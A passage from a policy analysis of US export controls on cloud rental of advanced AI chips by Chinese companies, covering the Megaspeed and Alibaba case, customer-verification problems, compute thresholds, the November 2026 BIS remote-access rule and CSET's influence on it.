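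Some of the Malaysian subsidiary's hardware orders for Megaspeed closely match the Alibaba agreements. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and the subsidiary ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Another entry among the Alibaba deals adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity, or exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 Blackwell modules the subsidiary ordered in July 2025. The matches suggest, but do not prove, that Megaspeed was buying equipment to fill Alibaba's orders. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers fulfilled or who used the machines.

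The records list four large orders totaling 6,516 H100 and H200 servers. If each server holds eight chips, as such servers usually do, and the orders do not overlap, that is about 52,000 chips. This would be slightly more than the 48,000 chips Heim and Egan give for a two-month training run at the 10^26 threshold, though there is no evidence that anyone used the chips together.

The smuggling allegation remains unproven. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore followed in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. AsiaOne reported that no authority had found Megaspeed in violation of the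 rules, and the records Reuters reviewed do not show hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

CSET's estimate described January 2024 and mainly concerned customers of American providers, so none of this refutes it. The evidence supports the forecast that demand would grow, and it grew quickly. By late 2024, Megaspeed's records included monthly computing agreements with Alibaba's subsidiary worth $14 million to $16 million each. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that in November 2026, after the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve more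 foreign capacity before Washington could tighten the rules.

CSET's explanations for why the problem was small have held up less well. Chinese data law did not stop Alibaba or ByteDance from training their main models abroad. CSET had also expected Chinese companies to feel more comfortable with Chinese-owned data centres, but when BIS made it hard for those data centres to get new chips, the customers rented from other operators. By 2025, advice that relied on the problem being small needed to be reconsidered.

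### Who the customer is

CSET agrees with Heim and Egan that restrictions on cloud access depend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The facts a provider must check depend on the rule. It needs to know a customer's legal identity for the Entity List, their location for a ban on users in China, and their ultimate owner for a headquarters test, which BIS applied to large cloud rentals in November 2026.

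Apex shows why a provider cannot rely on only one of these facts. The Singapore company rented computing power in Southeast Asia and was not on the Entity List until November 2026. Alibaba owns it, but a provider that checked only its name and address would have found no link to China. Location is also hard to verify over a network, because customers can use VPNs to make their traffic appear to come from another country. Even a correct location may mislead, since an engineer in Singapore can work for a company in Hangzhou.

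Shell companies, which do little business of their own and may exist to hold contracts or assets for others, make ownership harder to trace. Heim and Egan recommend that providers ask for a customer's key personnel and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. This helps only if the answers are true or the provider can check them. Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, controlled the company until late 2023, then transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Anyone checking Megaspeed's ownership in 2024 would also have had to ask who controlled Swiftdata. AFP reporters visited the group's addresses for The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) and found a locked office without visible staff in Singapore and a two-desk room in a Bangkok coworking space. Neither is evidence of wrongdoing, but a provider may learn little from the registered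 address of a company with billions of dollars in recorded contracts.

Customer checks are harder when computing time is resold, because the provider may know the reseller but not the actual user. Shenzhen University obtained its Amazon account through a reseller. Checks can work in such cases only if each seller in the chain must identify its customers and pass the information on, and one careless or dishonest reseller is enough to defeat them.

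Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, so most of the work of checking customers would fall on cloud providers, and the expense might lead some foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips. That risk seems limited for now, because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. Heim and Egan thought the cost would be manageable under their own scheme. Financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but banks have to check every customer, while cloud providers would check only the few above the threshold.

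### Reporting large training runs

A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is computing. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' programs and data, and some sell services designed to make looking technically impossible. Heim and Egan therefore suggest relying on signs a provider can observe from outside. Training a large model requires many chips in one cluster that constantly exchange data but send little outside it. A cluster running a finished model for the public steadily sends answers to many addresses.

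Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. The order's initial definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers. Heim and Egan supported the threshold but wanted the reporting requirement to cover other kinds of dangerous models.

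Commerce published its proposal at the end of January 2024, less than two weeks after CSET's comment, and does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, which removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the duty to verify customers also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. By June 2026 members of Congress were again proposing KYC rules for cloud companies, which suggests that Commerce had not put its own into force.

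CSET regarded a compute threshold as an imperfect way to identify large models, but knew of none better. If the threshold is too low, officials receive more reports than they can review, and if it is too high, they miss smaller models that are still dangerous. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train with less computing power, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. They can also divide the work among data centres or providers so that no operator sees the whole run. The amount of computing also does not show what a model can do. Dangerous abilities may appear only after several rounds of training, or once people have begun to use the model, and CSET knew of no standard definition of a dangerous ability. It suggested that BIS could avoid some of these judgements by treating all large models alike and responding according to who the developer was. BIS might also begin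 by requiring only notifications, and adjust the threshold as it learned from them.

The rentals reported since then give a rough idea of what a threshold of 10^26 operations would catch. If a Blackwell chip does a little over twice the work of an H100, then on Heim and Egan's other assumptions Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach the threshold in about three months, while INF Tech's 2,300 would need about a year and a half. But Tencent's provider is Japanese, so a reporting duty on American providers would not have covered even the larger rental. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule limits the computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies to 12,000,000 of total processing performance, the EAR's unit for adding up the power of chips. This limit does not depend on detecting a training run.

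Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. Accounts of the bill differ on how much it would require. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes an amendment that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. But a draft on a U.S. House of Representatives form gives the bill's purpose as "to require know your customer rules", and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that Moolenaar said it would require providers to verify their users' identity. The accounts are compatible if providers must check their customers but may choose whether to report suspected misuse. The draft may also be out of date, since its heading refers to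 the 2025 session of Congress.

Voluntary reporting would let a provider alert the government to a suspicious customer, but the provider would have little reason to do so if the customer was paying well. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that some companies do only what the law literally requires, and that directors' duty to maximise profits encourages this. The draft also refers only to American cloud companies and "United States data centers", so it would not cover Megaspeed in Malaysia or Tencent's provider in Japan.

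## What the government did, and how far CSET influenced it

In November 2026 the US government restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies by extending a test that BIS first wrote in October 2023.

### From the headquarters test to the Remote Access Security Act

The October 2023 rule in which BIS asked for public comments also introduced the headquarters test. Suppliers now needed a licence to send controlled chips to any company that was based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was, even if the company operated elsewhere. The requirement began on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). ByteDance could therefore no longer fill its own data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia's best chips, but it could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

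President Biden's administration went much further in its last days. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new control on some AI models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as simplifying licensing for both large and small orders. The worldwide system would have let BIS attach conditions to chip shipments to nearly every country where Chinese companies rented chips. But in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

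As a side effect, that announcement left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved the test for those chips out of its original section and into the new worldwide requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing. The uncertainty lasted about a year, until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the chips needed a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Nvidia's best chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, in unknown numbers. BIS's guidance did not require data centres to stop using them. CSET had relied on the headquarters test when it judged in January 2024 that few Chinese customers would use controlled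 chips abroad.

The same month it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned that a company might need a licence to ship chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train a model for a customer headquartered in China and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS was applying existing controls, so a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot was unaffected. But BIS was already using controls on chip shipments to regulate the chips' later rental, a year and a half before the November 2026 rule.

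The next rule concerned chips going to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 15 January, opened the way to approving some sales of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The company receiving the chips must run know-your-customer checks that keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with an ultimate parent there. BIS was thus asking about both location and ownership, but it imposed the customer checks as a condition of the chip licence and placed no general duty on cloud providers.

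Three days before BIS published that rule, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the government control remote access under the 2018 export control statute, as it already can exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. BIS could then require a licence for renting a chip, even if the chip never moved. Representative Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the bill, told Congress that physical export controls let China reach American technology "through the cloud", according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Tang's report for the Associated Press, published ten months after the House vote, mentioned no Senate vote.

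The bill's effect will depend on how Congress defines remote access. The EAR controls software and technology as well as chips, so a definition covering every use of a controlled item over a network could undo both BIS's 2009 opinion on computing capacity and its 2014 opinion on online software. Congress could instead limit the definition to dangerous uses, such as training a model that helps people build weapons. That would spare most cloud business, but providers would need to know what their customers were computing, and they often don't.

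### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Section 744.24 of the EAR now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrongly describes the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

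Suppose a server maker is about to ship Nvidia chips to an operator in Malaysia. It has to ask who will rent the operator's capacity and who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the operator will supply Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary above the limit, the server maker needs a licence because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese. The size of the shipment does not seem to matter, because the test is based on what the whole data centre provides. Even a few replacement servers would need a licence if the centre is over the limit.

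The supplier's responsibility depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If the operator convincingly said it would serve only local banks, the server maker has done nothing wrong. The operator becomes responsible if it later rents the chips to Alibaba. The EAR treats a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move, so the operator needs a licence first. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

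Two features keep companies from avoiding the control by moving or repackaging the hardware. The EAR normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has removed this exemption for the control. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to chips made abroad using American technology. A Malaysian company can therefore need an American licence to resell a chip made in Taiwan to another Malaysian company.

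BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The July 2024 proposal on military and intelligence users, by contrast, included a presumption that BIS would refuse applications involving China. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees, because it considers them less of a threat. This is a large concession to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. The exemption also brings back a problem that the rest of the rule avoids, because a provider cannot tell whether it applies without knowing that the customer is recommending videos and not training a language model on the same machines.

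A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their chip suppliers file reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. This exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American provider's data centre in Malaysia would still come under section 744.24 if it supplied too much computing power to Chinese companies.

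### How many chips the limit allows

The limit is 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and takes the highest result. Nvidia's published figures for the H100 come to about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving out a shortcut that skips zeros:

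1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is therefore about 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It is about 333 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent reportedly rented through a Japanese provider would be 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit. Shenzhen University's account, at roughly one server, is about 1% of the limit.

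TPP measures how fast chips work, not the total work they do, so a data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a day is over the limit, while one that rents out 700 for ten years is not. At the limit, a customer would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which Heim and Egan wanted customer checks to begin. BIS says it chose a level of computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. Several hundred H100s can run a large model for many users, or train a smaller one, but they are far too few to train a frontier model in a useful time. The limit therefore covers much more than frontier training.

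The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run finished models at all ten sites.

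BIS's explanation leaves some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. In one place it refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, and in another to "companies". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups is over the limit if their capacity is added together, but far below it if each start-up is counted separately. Morrison Foerster lists the limit and the method of adding up capacity among the main subjects companies should consider commenting on.

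### Existing data centres and the lawyers' objections

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual way to describe the consequence of breaking a rule, and the likely reason for it is that a data centre that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips has not exported, re-exported or transferred anything. BIS can deny it more chips, which would hurt an operator that needs to expand, but it is less clear that continuing the service would itself be a violation.

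BIS also commented on whether earlier projects in which Chinese companies used chips remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable assertions". Companies have good grounds to contest any suggestion that such rentals were generally illegal, given what BIS had told them since 2009, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reads the earlier law the same way. The May 2025 policy statement supports the narrower claim that a supplier may have broken the rules if it knew its chips would train a model for Chinese military intelligence, not that every sale to a data centre with Chinese customers was unlawful.

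BIS is also open to criticism for issuing the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so operators with Chinese customers have to apply for licences, or prepare to end contracts, before they know whether BIS will change the limit.

Enforcement will depend heavily on access to future chips. A foreign operator with no American staff or assets may have little to fear from a fine, but it will need new Nvidia hardware within a few years. BIS also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. According to Tang, Malaysia's trade ministry had already said the country would not let others use it to get around export controls.

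### Where the rule departs from CSET's analysis

BIS attached the control to chips instead of "U.S. persons", which largely met CSET's objection that foreign providers would take over American providers' Chinese customers. A foreign provider such as Yotta now faces the same limit as Amazon's data centres abroad. CSET's concern that controls could help Chinese chipmakers remains.

The rule also covers different users from CSET's Goal 1, which was to keep controlled chips from everyone in China. These examples show where the two differ.

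| Rental | Falls under Goal 1? | Needs a licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance staff in Singapore train a language model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | No, the users are outside China | Yes, the parent company is Chinese |
| A German company's laboratory in Shanghai uses 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | No, the company is headquartered in Germany |
| A university in Shenzhen uses eight H100s in Japan | Yes | No, the amount is far below the limit |
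| Alibaba engineers in Hangzhou use 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Yes | Apparently not, because nobody exported the chips |

For large commercial developers, the headquarters test is probably the better choice, since Alibaba would still be covered if it moved its engineers to Singapore. The test would not cover a company that is run from China but has moved its headquarters elsewhere, or a foreign company's staff in Shanghai.

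The Virginia example shows the largest gap. The rule has the same limit as the headquarters test, which does not reach deliveries within the United States, although BIS's phrase "wherever located" could suggest that it covers data centres there. BIS also describes the rule's purpose as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers". American providers can therefore apparently go on renting chips in the United States to Chinese companies in any quantity, unless the "U.S. persons" rules bar them from supporting the customer. A Chinese developer may now find it easier to rent Nvidia chips in Virginia than in Johor. However, the U.S. government can monitor, question and cut off a provider on its own territory far more easily than one in Malaysia. Closing the gap would require using the "U.S. persons" control or changing the law, for example through the Remote Access Security Act.

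### What the documents show about CSET's influence

CSET submitted its analysis to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2024, in response to the agency's request. Officials therefore had the argument available, but this doesn't show that they used it. BIS also apparently did not write the rule it issued. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. CSET's comment to BIS is weaker evidence of influence if other departments drafted the rule.

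The arrangement probably reflects a dispute within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. According to Tang, Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but it is unlikely to have been its origin, since the 132-page document appeared within days. Wiley described the rule as "long-awaited".

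BIS explained the new control as a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, which CSET had praised, but only after BIS introduced it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) without mentioning CSET or any other research. In arguing for the Remote Access Security Act, Lawler draws the same distinction as CSET between shipping a chip and using it through the cloud. But BIS had drawn it in 2009, and the Financial Times had brought it to wide attention before CSET wrote about it, so Lawler could have learned of it from many places.

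The rule's content is no better evidence of CSET's influence. CSET had advised against a broad control on Chinese companies that included commercial ones, but the drafters adopted one. They also addressed several of CSET's concerns by covering foreign competitors, leaving out small customers and having applications reviewed individually, which will give officials some information about who is renting. But any chip company or cloud provider consulted on the rule would have had its own reasons to ask for most of these measures.
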